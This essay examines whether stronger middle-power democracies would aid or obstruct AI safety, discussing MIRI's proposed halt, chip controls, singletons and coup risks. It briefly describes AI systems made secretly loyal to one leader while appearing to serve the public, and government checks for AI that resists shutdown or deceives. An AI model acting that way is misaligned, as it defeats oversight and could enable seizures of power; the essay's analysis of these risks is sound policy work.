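People who fear an AI catastrophe above all have a reason to want fewer independent powers, including democratic ones. They argue that the world will be safe only if the governments that could build a dangerous AI can agree on limits, check that everyone keeps to them and stop anyone who doesn't. Each additional independent power makes this harder, because it can refuse to sign, has interests the others must satisfy, and controls territory where somebody could hide a project. Even a friendly, well-governed country like Canada adds to the difficulty, though presumably less than a hostile state would.

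As a toy model, suppose that a halt to AI development needs the consent of *n* states, and that each agrees independently with probability *p*. The probability that they all agree is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 80%, two states reach agreement 64% of the time, but seven states only 21% of the time. Seven states also form 21 pairs that must trust or inspect each other, while two states form one. Real governments don't decide independently. If the United States and China had agreed, Canada would find it hard to refuse. Also, *n* includes only the states whose refusal would block the agreement, and most countries' refusal would not. The worry is that strengthening middle powers would make it easier for them to refuse and would add some of them to *n*.

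### Alignment first

One reader replied to Davidson's essay that the main obstacle to a good future is working out how to align a superintelligence with human intentions at all. The reader thought it pointless to accept a higher risk of misaligned superintelligence to give some nations a larger share of the future, because Canada's influence, for example, would not matter to Canadians if a misaligned AI killed everyone.

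The force of this objection depends on the size of the risks. Let *m* be the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI and *V* the average value of the future if there is no such catastrophe. Sharing power among more states is better if

$$(1 - m_{shared})\,V_{shared} > (1 - m_{few})\,V_{few}$$

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Suppose that this is the risk with power in few hands, and that strong middle powers would raise it to 15%. A future with shared power would then have to be about 6% better than one with concentrated power to make up for the extra risk. It would be about 9% better if sharing power cut the chance of a permanent and worthless tyranny from 10% to 2%. But if strong middle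 powers raised the extinction risk to 20%, the future would have to be 12.5% better, and the same reduction in the chance of tyranny would not be enough.

Apart from the 10%, these figures are invented. The objection also assumes that stronger middle powers make misalignment more likely, whereas Davidson hopes they would press the leaders to slow down. Caring most about alignment is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer keeping power in few hands, because the choice depends on how each kind of power affects the risk of misalignment.

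### One dominant democracy

The simplest way to limit the number of countries with advanced AI is for the United States to win the race to develop it outright. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, Davidson himself calls it extremely important that democracies develop advanced AI before authoritarian states do. A country with a long lead also has time to stop and test its systems, which is harder when a rival is a few weeks behind.

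*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an American national project modelled on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. To succeed, the project would probably have to prevent unauthorised AI development, for instance by absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers an extreme case in which the US government takes direct control of all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. By monopolising computing power, the government could in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without nationalising any company. European and Canadian developers also depend on American chips, so the monopoly could stop them too, leaving their countries with only the access the US government chose to give.

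A milder version would give allies a vote. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) objects that a national project lets one country make decisions that could affect all of humanity. It proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies, which would do its largest training runs at one cluster controlled by several decision-makers. This should make misuse harder, but only if the other members could stop Washington, which they probably couldn't if the cluster were on American soil.

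Davidson is closer to this position than his list of benefits suggests. He told Gultasli that concentrating more chips in one training run brings disproportionate returns, so no army will want a model half as intelligent as the best one. He therefore expects perhaps one major project in China and a few in the United States, with allied democracies bargaining for access. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether allies should rely on a formal vote or on their hold over the chip supply.

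### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to proceed safely, which they think could take decades. They accept that this would give up the American lead.

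The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. The Council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore their recommendations and adopt amendments without their consent. Scher and colleagues expect that the Council might later admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". They want to keep it small because an agreement with fewer vetoes is easier to change when the technology changes.

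The main limits are as follows:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Permitted training above 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

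The ban on new models starts at a hundredth of California's frontier threshold. Sixteen H100s would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the ban's limit, so the owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could not easily cheat. The draft also restricts research on better training methods, because they would let people build dangerous models with fewer operations.

Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and reluctant ones might face sanctions. Countries that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips or the machines for making them. If any state moved towards superintelligence anyway, members could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The terms are this severe because others would soon catch up with the countries that paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that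 an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain a couple of years. Every country would therefore have to comply, although the agreement could begin with the consent of the United States and China alone.

Middle powers would lose much of their leverage. Transfers of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the Council's consensus, so either China or the United States could stop ASML from selling to a Japanese factory. A country that withdrew would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, so South Korea would lose a major industry if it left.

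In return, middle powers would escape the danger they most need leverage against. Without an intelligence explosion or a superintelligence, Germany and Japan would keep roughly the influence that their economies and armies give them now. That could be a good bargain for them and for everyone else, if the halt held. But the leaders would keep their existing models, because the draft lets people go on running AI trained before the agreement. That was easier to accept in November 2025 than in April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking.

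There is also no political will for MIRI's proposal, as Scher and colleagues admit. They suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement in stages.

### Why weaker blocs would make a halt harder

Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft, has since examined how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) bases the hope for a halt on the current position of the United States and China. They are the main AI developers as well as the dominant powers, so each could plausibly bring its allies into an agreement. If AI development spread to more countries, there would be more governments to appease. The two powers also could no longer count on bringing other states along if more of them stopped clearly siding with either one.

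Barnett classes such geopolitical changes, and a war between the United States and China, as difficult to reverse. They would make it harder to track chips, get states to accept inspections and deter cheating. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. A secret training run depends on how many chips are unmonitored, however small their share of the world's total. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it takes effect.

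Barnett recommends that governments have fewer chips sold directly to small buyers and offer those buyers remote access through the cloud instead. He also wants to keep chip production concentrated, with manufacturing equipment going only to countries likely to accept future inspections. Middle powers have good reason to dislike the advice about the cloud. After June 2026, a government that depends on American services knows how quickly it could lose them, and will want chips on its own soil. That wish is partly compatible with Barnett's aims, because his main concern is with chips that are scattered or hidden, and inspectors can monitor a large, declared data centre in Germany as easily as one in Texas.

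He makes his argument about blocs briefly and gives no historical cases of middle powers obstructing a comparable agreement. He also doesn't explain why independent states would oppose a halt. France might defy Washington on trade and still want to stop superintelligence. The more certain drawback of independence is that the leading powers could promise each other less. China might hesitate to stop if the United States could not vouch for a Europe that had its own chips and frontier developers. This problem is much larger for a Europe that can build superintelligence than for one that can only refuse to sell lithography machines.

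### Whether every state must join

MIRI's own argument weakens the claim that every independent power has a veto. In reply to the objection that countries outside a halt to AI development could carry on, its Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition can succeed without every state if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and remote access to them. Outsiders could not easily reproduce the supply chain, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. The coalition could meanwhile watch for secret projects and disrupt them if necessary.

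Non-member countries could still undermine the rules. Leading researchers might move to them, companies based in them might undercut those that obeyed the rules, and a member might use a non-member's territory for a secret project. The proposal includes import bans on AI services, interviews with researchers, paid work for former AI developers and the threat of arrest for people who did banned research abroad. It would also give members access to shared computing power and help poorer members with the costs.

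If the MIRI Technical Governance Team is right, a hundred more independent countries without chips would make monitoring more expensive but would hardly threaten the halt. The Netherlands or Taiwan, which the team names as key participants alongside the United States and China, could threaten it by staying out and selling to everyone. The number of powers therefore matters less than who controls the chips and the machines that make them. Some middle powers can already obstruct a halt. Making middle powers richer or better defended would give few others that ability, but helping more of them acquire frontier developers or large hidden stocks of chips would give it to many.

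But the number of states that matter could grow over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of three each year, and Barnett cites estimates as high as sixty. Even at the lower rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years, and 16 H100s could train it in three days instead of two years. The research ban is meant to prevent such gains. If it failed, almost any country could host a dangerous project, and a halt would depend on governments everywhere being willing and able to police their own territory. Strong, competent states would then help the halt if they supported it.

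### An international project and the singleton

Scher and his colleagues suggest conditions for lifting a halt, one of which is a globally monitored AI project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible version in which states develop AI together while everyone else remains under restrictions. The states could then spend more time and money on safety without fearing that a competitor would overtake them. This would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and the project might become powerful relative to any single member.

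Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice, even if nobody intended it. If that project were multinational, its voting rules would then be something like a world constitution, and a secure vote in it might be worth more to Canada than a frontier model of its own.

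Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which is presented as work in progress, explores what an international collaboration might look like. One possible template is Intelsat, the body through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. In a Forethought podcast on the series, Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discuss using this template to treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project, and consider which voting structures might make a US-led coalition viable. Middle powers would be partners in such a coalition, but they would have to negotiate their rights before the project became too strong to bargain with.

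The most extreme concentration of power would be a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), this agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain. The definition leaves open who rules and how, so a singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. Even a set of global norms would qualify if it included effective means of enforcing itself. Middle powers could keep their parliaments, taxes and laws under a singleton that only prevented war and banned a few dangerous technologies, but a more intrusive one could take all of these away.

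If MIRI's Council succeeded, it would come close to being a singleton on AI training. It would not be a full singleton, because the United States and China could block each other and would remain military rivals.

A singleton could solve problems that separate governments can't, such as arms races or the spread of technologies with which a small group could kill millions. But its power to prevent internal threats would also protect it from reformers, so a bad singleton might last indefinitely. Its character when it forms is therefore crucial. Even someone who wants an eventual singleton could want strong middle-power democracies beforehand, so that one government does not write its rules alone.

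### The danger that someone seizes power

The main objection to concentrating power this way is that a small group could seize it or its lawful holders could abuse it. AI makes both easier. A president who wants to rule illegally today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse orders or quietly delay them. In his interview with Gultasli, Davidson warns that leaders could replace these people with AI systems built for complete obedience. A head of state could then command drones and robots, and a company's chief executive could direct millions of AI workers to try to take over the government.

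Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Davidson helped to write, explains why a single project would make such coups more likely. Its leaders could more easily keep the best systems for themselves, because no Western rival would have anything similar and they would face no commercial pressure to sell. They could also make the AI secretly loyal to one person while it appeared to serve the public. This would be harder to detect because there would be fewer independent experts outside the project. A single project would also be closer to the US government, so each would be less able to restrain the other.

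The authors weigh this danger against the possible benefits of centralising:

| Issue | Reasons for one project | Reasons for several |
|---|---|---|
| Competition in the West | No Western rival to beat, so more time for safety | Regulation could also slow companies down, and they may compete to look safe |
| Competition with China | Pooled chips might lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause | China might centralise too, and bureaucracy might slow the American project |
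| Theft of models | Fewer systems to protect, with more government help | A bigger target might attract earlier and more serious attacks |
| Abuse of power | A good design could include checks and let many companies sell access | A project could abandon such rules more easily than it could escape real competitors |

Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power, and Forethought has seen no design that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks. Its analysis is a rough research note, and the conclusion depends on judgements about several large effects that nobody has measured.

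The note also makes a clearer case for having several projects than for having several powers. Three American companies can check one another for secret loyalties, but they all answer to the same president, and in June 2026 a single order cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's newest models. Experts and companies under another government would be harder to silence, but they could check for secret loyalties only if they had access to the models and the skill to examine them. This is an argument for strong technical institutions in middle powers, even if those countries never build a frontier model.

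Scher and colleagues cite the fear of tyranny as a reason for their proposed halt. They argue that, on the present course, between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. A halt would prevent anyone from having that power while governments worked out how to share it. They concede that tracking researchers and centralising chips could help an authoritarian government. Their Council could certainly bully smaller states, but it would not have an army of obedient superintelligent machines. The danger of a coup is therefore a much stronger argument against a single national project to build superintelligence than against an agreement between two rivals to prevent it.

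## Are several democracies safer than one, and do they learn more?

If an American president could use obedient AI systems to seize power, it would matter a great deal whether other democracies could carry on without the United States. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson therefore puts insurance first among the benefits of strong middle powers. He also expects several countries to learn more from experiments than one could. Both arguments depend on the countries being different from one another, and the ways they differ matter more than their number.

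### The arithmetic of insurance

Suppose each democracy has a 20% chance of becoming a dictatorship during the transition to transformative AI. If one democracy dominates the world, there is a 20% chance that the world ends up dominated by a dictatorship. If five democracies hold power and their risks are independent, the probability that all five become dictatorships is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

Now suppose that half of each country's risk comes from a shock that would bring down all five. Let *c* be the probability of this shock, *q* the probability that a country fails when the shock doesn't happen, and *n* the number of countries. Then

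$$P(\text{all fail}) = c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

If *c* is 10%, *q* must be about 11% for each country's total risk to stay at 20%. The probability that all five fail is then about 10%, roughly three hundred times what it would be if their failures were independent. With two democracies it would be 11.1%, and with fifty still 10%, so democracies beyond the first two or three add almost no safety. Halving the shared shock to 5% would halve the probability that all five fail, even if each country's total risk stayed at 20%.

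So the democracies' independence from one another matters more than their number, though even in the pessimistic case, having several halves the risk from 20% to 10%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real risks.

The calculation also assumes that one surviving democracy is enough. If at least three of the five had to survive to contain the others, the arrangement would fail 5.8% of the time with independent risks and 11% of the time with the shared shock. And if the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, an American dictator could end freedom in Canada and Japan however good their constitutions were, so the risk would be back at 20%. The other democracies therefore provide insurance only if they have some power of their own. Having more countries also makes it more likely that at least one will fail, and with five independent risks that chance is 67%. This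 is tolerable if the others can contain the failed state, but not for technologies with which a single state could do worldwide harm.

### What could bring them all down together

Advanced AI could easily make the failures of democracies less independent. If courts, ministries and armies in five countries relied on one company's model, a flaw or a secret loyalty in that model would affect all of them. A single supplier could also fail everyone at once, as happened when Anthropic switched off its newest models worldwide in June 2026. A method of swaying voters with AI that worked in one election would soon be for sale in other countries. And if AI replaced workers quickly across rich countries, many governments would lose tax revenue from wages just as their citizens lost the power to strike.

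This counts against Davidson's advice to adopt American AI widely, which would make the British and Japanese systems of government depend on the same few models. Parliaments, courts and election offices could partly remedy this by keeping a second model from a different supplier. That would cost far less than building a frontier model, but it would help less if the second model had been trained on the outputs of the first.

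No authority in the middle powers is responsible for noticing a shared fault. Schwab and colleagues found that, in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, every duty to report serious AI incidents requires one company or public body to report on what it controls itself. Nobody has to combine the reports across models or countries. If the same model failed in Korean and British banks, different offices would learn of the failures, if any office did.

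Some evidence also suggests that democracies already rise and fall together. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, from the University of Gothenburg, counts the countries that are becoming markedly less democratic. There were fewer than a dozen 25 years ago, 28 ten years ago and 44 in 2025. In 1992, just after the Cold War, 73 countries were becoming more democratic. If democracies failed independently, their declines would not cluster this much, though some clustering is expected because a decline often lasts for years. The 44 governments also use similar methods, with 32 increasing media censorship and 30 increasing repression of civil society. Leaders may be copying one another or responding to the same conditions, and either would make having several democracies weaker insurance against the failure of one.

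Much of this evidence rests on experts' judgements. Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at more objective indicators, such as how incumbents fare in elections, and found little sign of a global decline in the preceding decade. They suggest that the experts may have become more pessimistic. If so, some of the apparent correlation between countries comes from that change in the experts' outlook.

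### Which democracies are holding up

Davidson writes that many middle-power democracies look more robust than the American one. The V-Dem Institute's ratings support this for some countries but not others. The institute defines an electoral democracy as having free and fair multiparty elections and adequate freedom of speech and association. In a liberal democracy, courts and the legislature also restrain the government, and the law protects civil liberties. The institute counts a country as declining once small yearly losses on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy add up to more than 0.1.

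| Country | Rating at the end of 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, Taiwan | Liberal democracy | No marked decline |
| France | Liberal, near the lower boundary | No marked decline |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | Decline has ended |
| Italy | Liberal, near the lower boundary | Declining |
| Canada | Electoral, near the upper boundary | No marked decline |
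| United Kingdom | Electoral, near the upper boundary | Declining |
| Brazil | Electoral, near the upper boundary | Recovering |
| Poland | Electoral democracy | Recovering |
| United States | Electoral, near the upper boundary | Declining |

The United States lost its rating as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its score on the institute's 0-to-1 index of liberal democracy has fallen by 0.218 since 2023. Since 2000, only six single-year falls anywhere have been larger, five after military coups and one when Tunisia's president seized extra powers. American elections are so far largely unaffected, so voters still have a way to reverse the trend. The United States already scored below some allies before the present administration. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave it 84 points out of 100 for 2024 in *Freedom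 in the World 2025*, compared with 96 for Japan and 97 for Canada.

But the United Kingdom and Italy joined the list of declining countries in the same year as the United States. Britain declined mainly because of a loss of freedom of expression and media freedom. The V-Dem Institute newly identified ten countries as declining, six of them in Europe or North America. Davidson's claim therefore fits Germany and Japan much better than it fits his own country.

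A democracy can also rate highly without being robust. Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010, and it has since lost 0.451 on the index, more than any other country in a comparable decline. How a country copes with an attack on its institutions is better evidence of robustness. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tried to impose martial law and failed, and the V-Dem Institute has taken the country off its list of decliners. Of the ten countries now reversing an earlier decline, five never lost their democracy and three lost it but quickly restored it.

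The institute also warns that a democracy that begins to decline is more likely to break down than to survive. Of the 44 declining countries, 28 began as democracies, and 15 of those (54%) have broken down. This rate is a poor estimate of the odds for Britain or the United States. The list leaves out countries that have recovered, such as South Korea, and countries that have settled into stable autocracy, such as Türkiye. Eight of the 13 survivors were identified as declining only in the last two years, so their outcome isn't known yet. We also can't infer from these cases how a democracy would fare if its government no longer needed human soldiers and officials.

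### Helping democracies without helping autocracies

Many middle powers are not democracies. The V-Dem Institute rates Saudi Arabia as a closed autocracy, and India, Indonesia, Mexico and Türkiye as electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair. Strengthening these governments would add independent powers, but they would not be democracies.

Some kinds of help can go to democracies alone. A supplier can promise named countries access to its models, and the members of a joint AI project can decide whom to admit. Other kinds help everyone. A good open-weight model is as useful to the Saudi government as to the Canadian one, and so is a treaty that stops superpowers from cutting off smaller states. From an impartial point of view that can be good, since Saudis also benefit from better medicine and protection against foreign coercion. But the help would also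 make the Saudi state better at watching its citizens.

A strict membership test would also cause problems. It would exclude India, which has almost 1.5 billion people and was reportedly among the countries given access to Claude Mythos Preview. If the EU joined as a bloc, it would bring in Hungary, which the V-Dem Institute still rated as an autocracy at the end of 2025. Members can also change after they join. If five members each had an independent 20% risk of becoming a dictatorship, it is more likely than not that at least one would.

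The club could then withdraw remote access to a shared model, but it could hardly take back chips or a copy of the model already in the member's territory. Assets that partners can switch off are safer if one member turns authoritarian, but they give each country less of the independence the club was meant to provide. One compromise would be to place the main computing centres in several of the sturdier democracies and require more than one government's consent to cut a member off, so that no single failure would be enough for someone to capture or disable the project.

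### Governments as laboratories

The classic statement of the argument from experiment is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, the 1932 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law requiring a licence to make and sell ice. He thought that a state could serve as a laboratory and "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country".

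Later economists doubted that governments would run enough experiments. Susan Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, pointed out that a politician who tries something new bears the blame if it fails, while other governments can copy it without taking that risk if it works. Suppose a trial costs 5 units and has a 10% chance of finding a policy worth 20 units to every country that adopts it. The country running the trial can expect to gain only 2, less than the cost, so it won't run it. If twenty countries would use the result, their combined expected gain is 40, well above the cost. Having more countries increases the total value of each discovery, but it also gives each government more neighbours whose experiments it can wait for.

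Steven Callander and Bård Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015) added a less obvious problem. In their model, districts with different preferences decide whether to experiment and which policy to try. Everyone would do best if the districts tried fairly similar policies, because each could then use the other's results. But a district that expects its neighbour to copy it has a reason to choose a policy the neighbour would not want, so that the neighbour has to experiment too. The districts' experiments end up too different for them to learn much from each other.

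Their remedy is for a central government to let the districts experiment and then impose one policy on all of them. Districts would then compete to have their own policies chosen, so each would try something that others could accept. No world government exists to do this for countries such as Japan and Canada, but the EU can do it for its members, and the hope of setting a global standard could have a similar effect elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report a disagreement about whether AI rules spread this way. One side holds that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full safety documents. The other replies that complying with the EU's code of practice means changing the model itself, which is expensive to do for one market.

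Another remedy is to pay for trials. In the early 1990s, American states could get exemptions from federal welfare rules if they evaluated the results, usually by comparing people under the new rules with a randomly chosen control group. A group of middle powers could similarly share the cost of a trial in one member country, on condition that it measured and published the results. This would deal with the free-riding, but probably not with ministers' fear of blame.

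### Europe after Rome

Walter Scheidel (2019) makes a much broader, historical version of the argument in *Escape from Rome*. He argues that Europe's path to modern prosperity began because no later empire reunited the territory Rome had held. A ruler who banned an idea or drove out merchants could expect a rival to welcome them. In China, by contrast, one court could end a promising activity across the whole country, as the Ming court did with its ocean voyages in the fifteenth century.

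Europe is only one case, and historians explain it in other ways. Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) attributes much of Europe's lead to conveniently located coal and to land and resources in the Americas. South Asia was also politically divided for long periods but did not industrialise first. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr agrees that division helped, but only because scholars in rival states read and criticised one another's work. If he is right, a world of several AI powers that classified all their research would be divided as Europe was but lack the exchange of ideas that made division useful. An impartial assessment would also have to include the harm, since much European innovation served wars and colonial conquest.

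The historical evidence that having several states is safer may be stronger than the evidence that it helps them learn. Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng (2018) argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that China's unity allowed lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime but left it more exposed to occasional disasters. This is what one would expect if a single large state is efficient while it works but has no backup when it fails. But the benefits of Europe's division took centuries to appear, and governments may have only a few years to learn how to live with transformative AI.

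### What countries could try after transformative AI

The main condition for a good experiment, found in Brandeis's phrase about risk to the rest of the country, is that the harm from a failure stays mostly inside the place that tried it. It must also be possible to stop the experiment, and the results must arrive while others can still use them.

The ownership of income from AI meets the first two conditions fairly well. One country could pay every citizen a yearly dividend, as Alaska has done from its oil fund since 1982. Another could provide free housing and services, and a third could give people shares they could sell. But as Schwab and colleagues observe, middle powers have to deal with models built by companies they cannot license or tax. So Canada could test ways of sharing out the money more easily than ways of collecting it, unless it bought large stakes in the companies, as Davidson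 proposes. The most important question is whether people whose labour the state no longer needs can keep their political influence, and that might take decades to find out.

Some democracies are already experimenting with AI in government. Brazil's courts must have their AI impact assessments audited and must report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. Japan has its ministries check generative AI before using it and again after a major update. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether a system would resist being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception. A bad result in any of these places would mostly hurt people there, and the government could go back to its old procedures as long as it still employed people who knew them.

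The legal status of AI systems is a harder case. One country could let an AI system own property and sign contracts, while its neighbours held a human owner responsible for everything the system did. An AI system that could own property in one country might then buy companies in others. A government that had recognised AI systems' rights could also find it legally and morally hard to withdraw them.

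Other choices cannot be tried locally. If one country allows the release of an open-weight model that helps people make weapons, copies will spread everywhere and no government can recall them. If a country attracts developers by letting them train superintelligence without safeguards, a loss of control there would harm everyone. When countries differ on these choices, the most reckless government decides for the rest. The experimentation argument therefore supports letting countries differ over taxes, courts and public services, but not over whether to build a superintelligence.

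The speed of AI progress also limits this argument. If AI research became ten times faster, a four-year trial would span forty years of progress at the old pace, and its results would describe systems no longer in use. Findings about people, such as how they respond to a guaranteed income, would last longer than findings about how to supervise a particular kind of model.

### How far AI rules differ now

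Schwab and colleagues show how much middle powers are already experimenting. They read 101 laws, strategies and guidelines issued in the twenty jurisdictions up to the end of July 2026, and coded 382 provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. South Africa had nothing that qualified. The other governments cover much the same subjects in very different legal forms. South Korea has a general AI law with detailed rules beneath it, the United Kingdom spreads its rules over sixteen documents, and Chile and Nigeria each have a single bill that has not passed.

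The rules differ in substance too. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer may try to prove otherwise. Korea's threshold is 10^26, and its strictest rules apply only if the model is also state of the art and meets a test of severity. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules, unless its developer won an exemption, but not Korea's. Governments also differ in how they address the danger that people might lose control of an AI system. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, while India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. New South Wales looks for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch, and the EU's code sets out when developers should not proceed.

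These differences are disappointing as a set of experiments, though. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of the 85 in force elsewhere. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern how people use AI and only 24 concern what a system is able to do. Most of these governments are thus testing rules for using the same imported models, and hardly any are testing different ways of building them, where mistakes might be most dangerous. Schwab and colleagues think the differences come mainly from the institutions each country started with, not from disagreement about what matters. Governments don't seem to be making their rules distinctive to stop others from copying them, the behavior Callander and Harstad's model would predict, but the results are still hard to compare.

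Measurement is the weakest part, because most of the provisions on testing name a kind of test without saying what would count as passing, and in 90 out of 136 the organisation responsible may or must assess itself. Written rules are also an unreliable guide to practice. Japan has no binding AI law of the kind the study looked for, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Another expert said that Chile's consumer agency only recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI, and chatbots on commercial websites there now identify themselves as machines. Any other country could copy this visible result at little expense.

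A more ambitious comparison would be between the EU and India. The EU fines companies that fail to report serious incidents, whereas India plans a national database in which reporting carries no threat of a penalty. Comparing the two could show which approach brings more failures to light, and whether fear of fines makes companies hide the smaller ones. Both would have to publish their reports and use the same definition of an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has already proposed a common list of 29 items for such reports, which they could use as a starting point.

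## Does bargaining among several powers produce better norms?

If a technology's failures would harm everyone, countries can't safely experiment with it separately, so they need common rules. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson expects these rules to be more ethical if several powers bargain over them, because each will appeal to shared norms. His examples are dividing up the resources of space and deciding whether to develop a dangerous technology. He doesn't explain why bargaining would have this effect, but political scientists have studied a mechanism that might produce it.

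### Why selfish negotiators give impartial reasons

In this literature, bargaining means trying to get one's way through promises and threats, and arguing means trying to get it by giving reasons. *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations* (Ulbert, Risse and Müller, 2004) points out that two parties who bargain only have to assess each other, for instance by judging whether the other would really walk away. Two parties who argue also need something outside themselves that both accept, such as an earlier treaty, a scientific finding or a widely held norm. An audience can also serve this purpose if both sides care who it thinks is right.

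Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, studied how assemblies wrote constitutions, mainly in America and France in the 1780s and in Eastern Europe after 1989. Self-interested groups usually defended their proposals in public as good for everybody. Large parties, which gain from majority voting, said that the country needed stable government, while small parties, which gain from proportional voting, talked about democracy and broad representation.

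This talk can change outcomes because an audience notices when speakers switch principles to suit themselves. Suppose the government with the best rockets says that asteroids should belong to whoever invests in mining them. It will then struggle to object when a rival invests more. Nobody would believe the government was sincere if its principle matched its interests in every case, so it has a reason to pick one that partly goes against them. Elster (2000) calls this the civilising force of hypocrisy and applies the idea to the American and French assemblies in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*.

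The force is often weak. At the American constitutional convention of 1787, both small and large states appealed to equality, the small states to argue for one vote per state and the large states to argue for votes in proportion to population. Elster also observes that nobody would gain from appealing to the public interest if nobody were moved by it. So the force depends on some listeners sincerely caring about the common good.

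Publicity also has drawbacks. The Americans met in secret because, as James Madison later explained, delegates who had taken a position in public would have felt obliged to stick to it. In secret they changed their minds more easily, but they also struck some very hard bargains. The French assembly of 1789 met in public and its members spoke only of the public interest, but many of them voted against their convictions because they feared the Paris crowds. Elster recommends mixing private committees and public debates, and thinks Spain may have come close to the right balance in 1978.

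### When reasons change the outcome

World politics has no single public and no common government, so the mechanism might not carry over. In *Let's Argue!*, Risse (2000) thinks it often does. He expects governments to argue in earnest when they are unsure what their interests are, know little about the situation they are in, and have differences that seem to allow only a passable solution to a shared problem. They must also share enough background to understand one another's reasons, and must treat one another as equals while they talk. Under these conditions, he argues, small states and campaign groups gain influence that their material strength would not give them.

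One of his two test cases is the negotiation that ended with a united Germany inside NATO, which the Soviet Union had long opposed. It is hard to know how much the arguments mattered, because the Soviet economy was failing and West Germany promised Moscow about 15 billion marks in aid and credit.

Ulbert and colleagues tried to separate the effects of arguing from those of bargaining, but found that real negotiations nearly always mix the two. Even cynical diplomats have to engage with the other side's reasons, because those who just repeat slogans lose influence. In several cases, more powerful states moved towards the arguments of weaker ones. But they warn that finding arguments throughout a negotiation doesn't show that those arguments affected the result. Better evidence is that a government's goals changed during the talks, or that governments gave the same reasons for accepting the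 result. If each gives a different reason, they probably just struck a compromise.

Davidson's claim is therefore most plausible when the negotiators have an audience they care about, nobody is sure who will gain from the rules, and no party is strong enough to dictate them. Having many independent powers makes the last condition more likely, but it doesn't guarantee the other two.

### The International Criminal Court

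Trinidad and Tobago put the idea of a permanent international criminal court back on the UN's agenda in 1989. Under a 1994 draft, the court would have needed the Security Council's permission to prosecute in any crisis the Council was already dealing with, so each of the five permanent members could have used its veto to protect itself and its friends. A group of around sixty states wanted a more independent court. Canada, Germany, Australia, the Netherlands and Norway were among its most active members, and hundreds of campaign organisations gave it legal advice and publicity.

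They largely got it in July 1998, when 120 states at a conference in Rome voted for the court's founding statute. Seven voted against, including the United States, China and Israel, and 21 abstained. The prosecutor can open a case without the Council if the judges agree. The Council can suspend a case for a year at a time, but any permanent member can veto the suspension.

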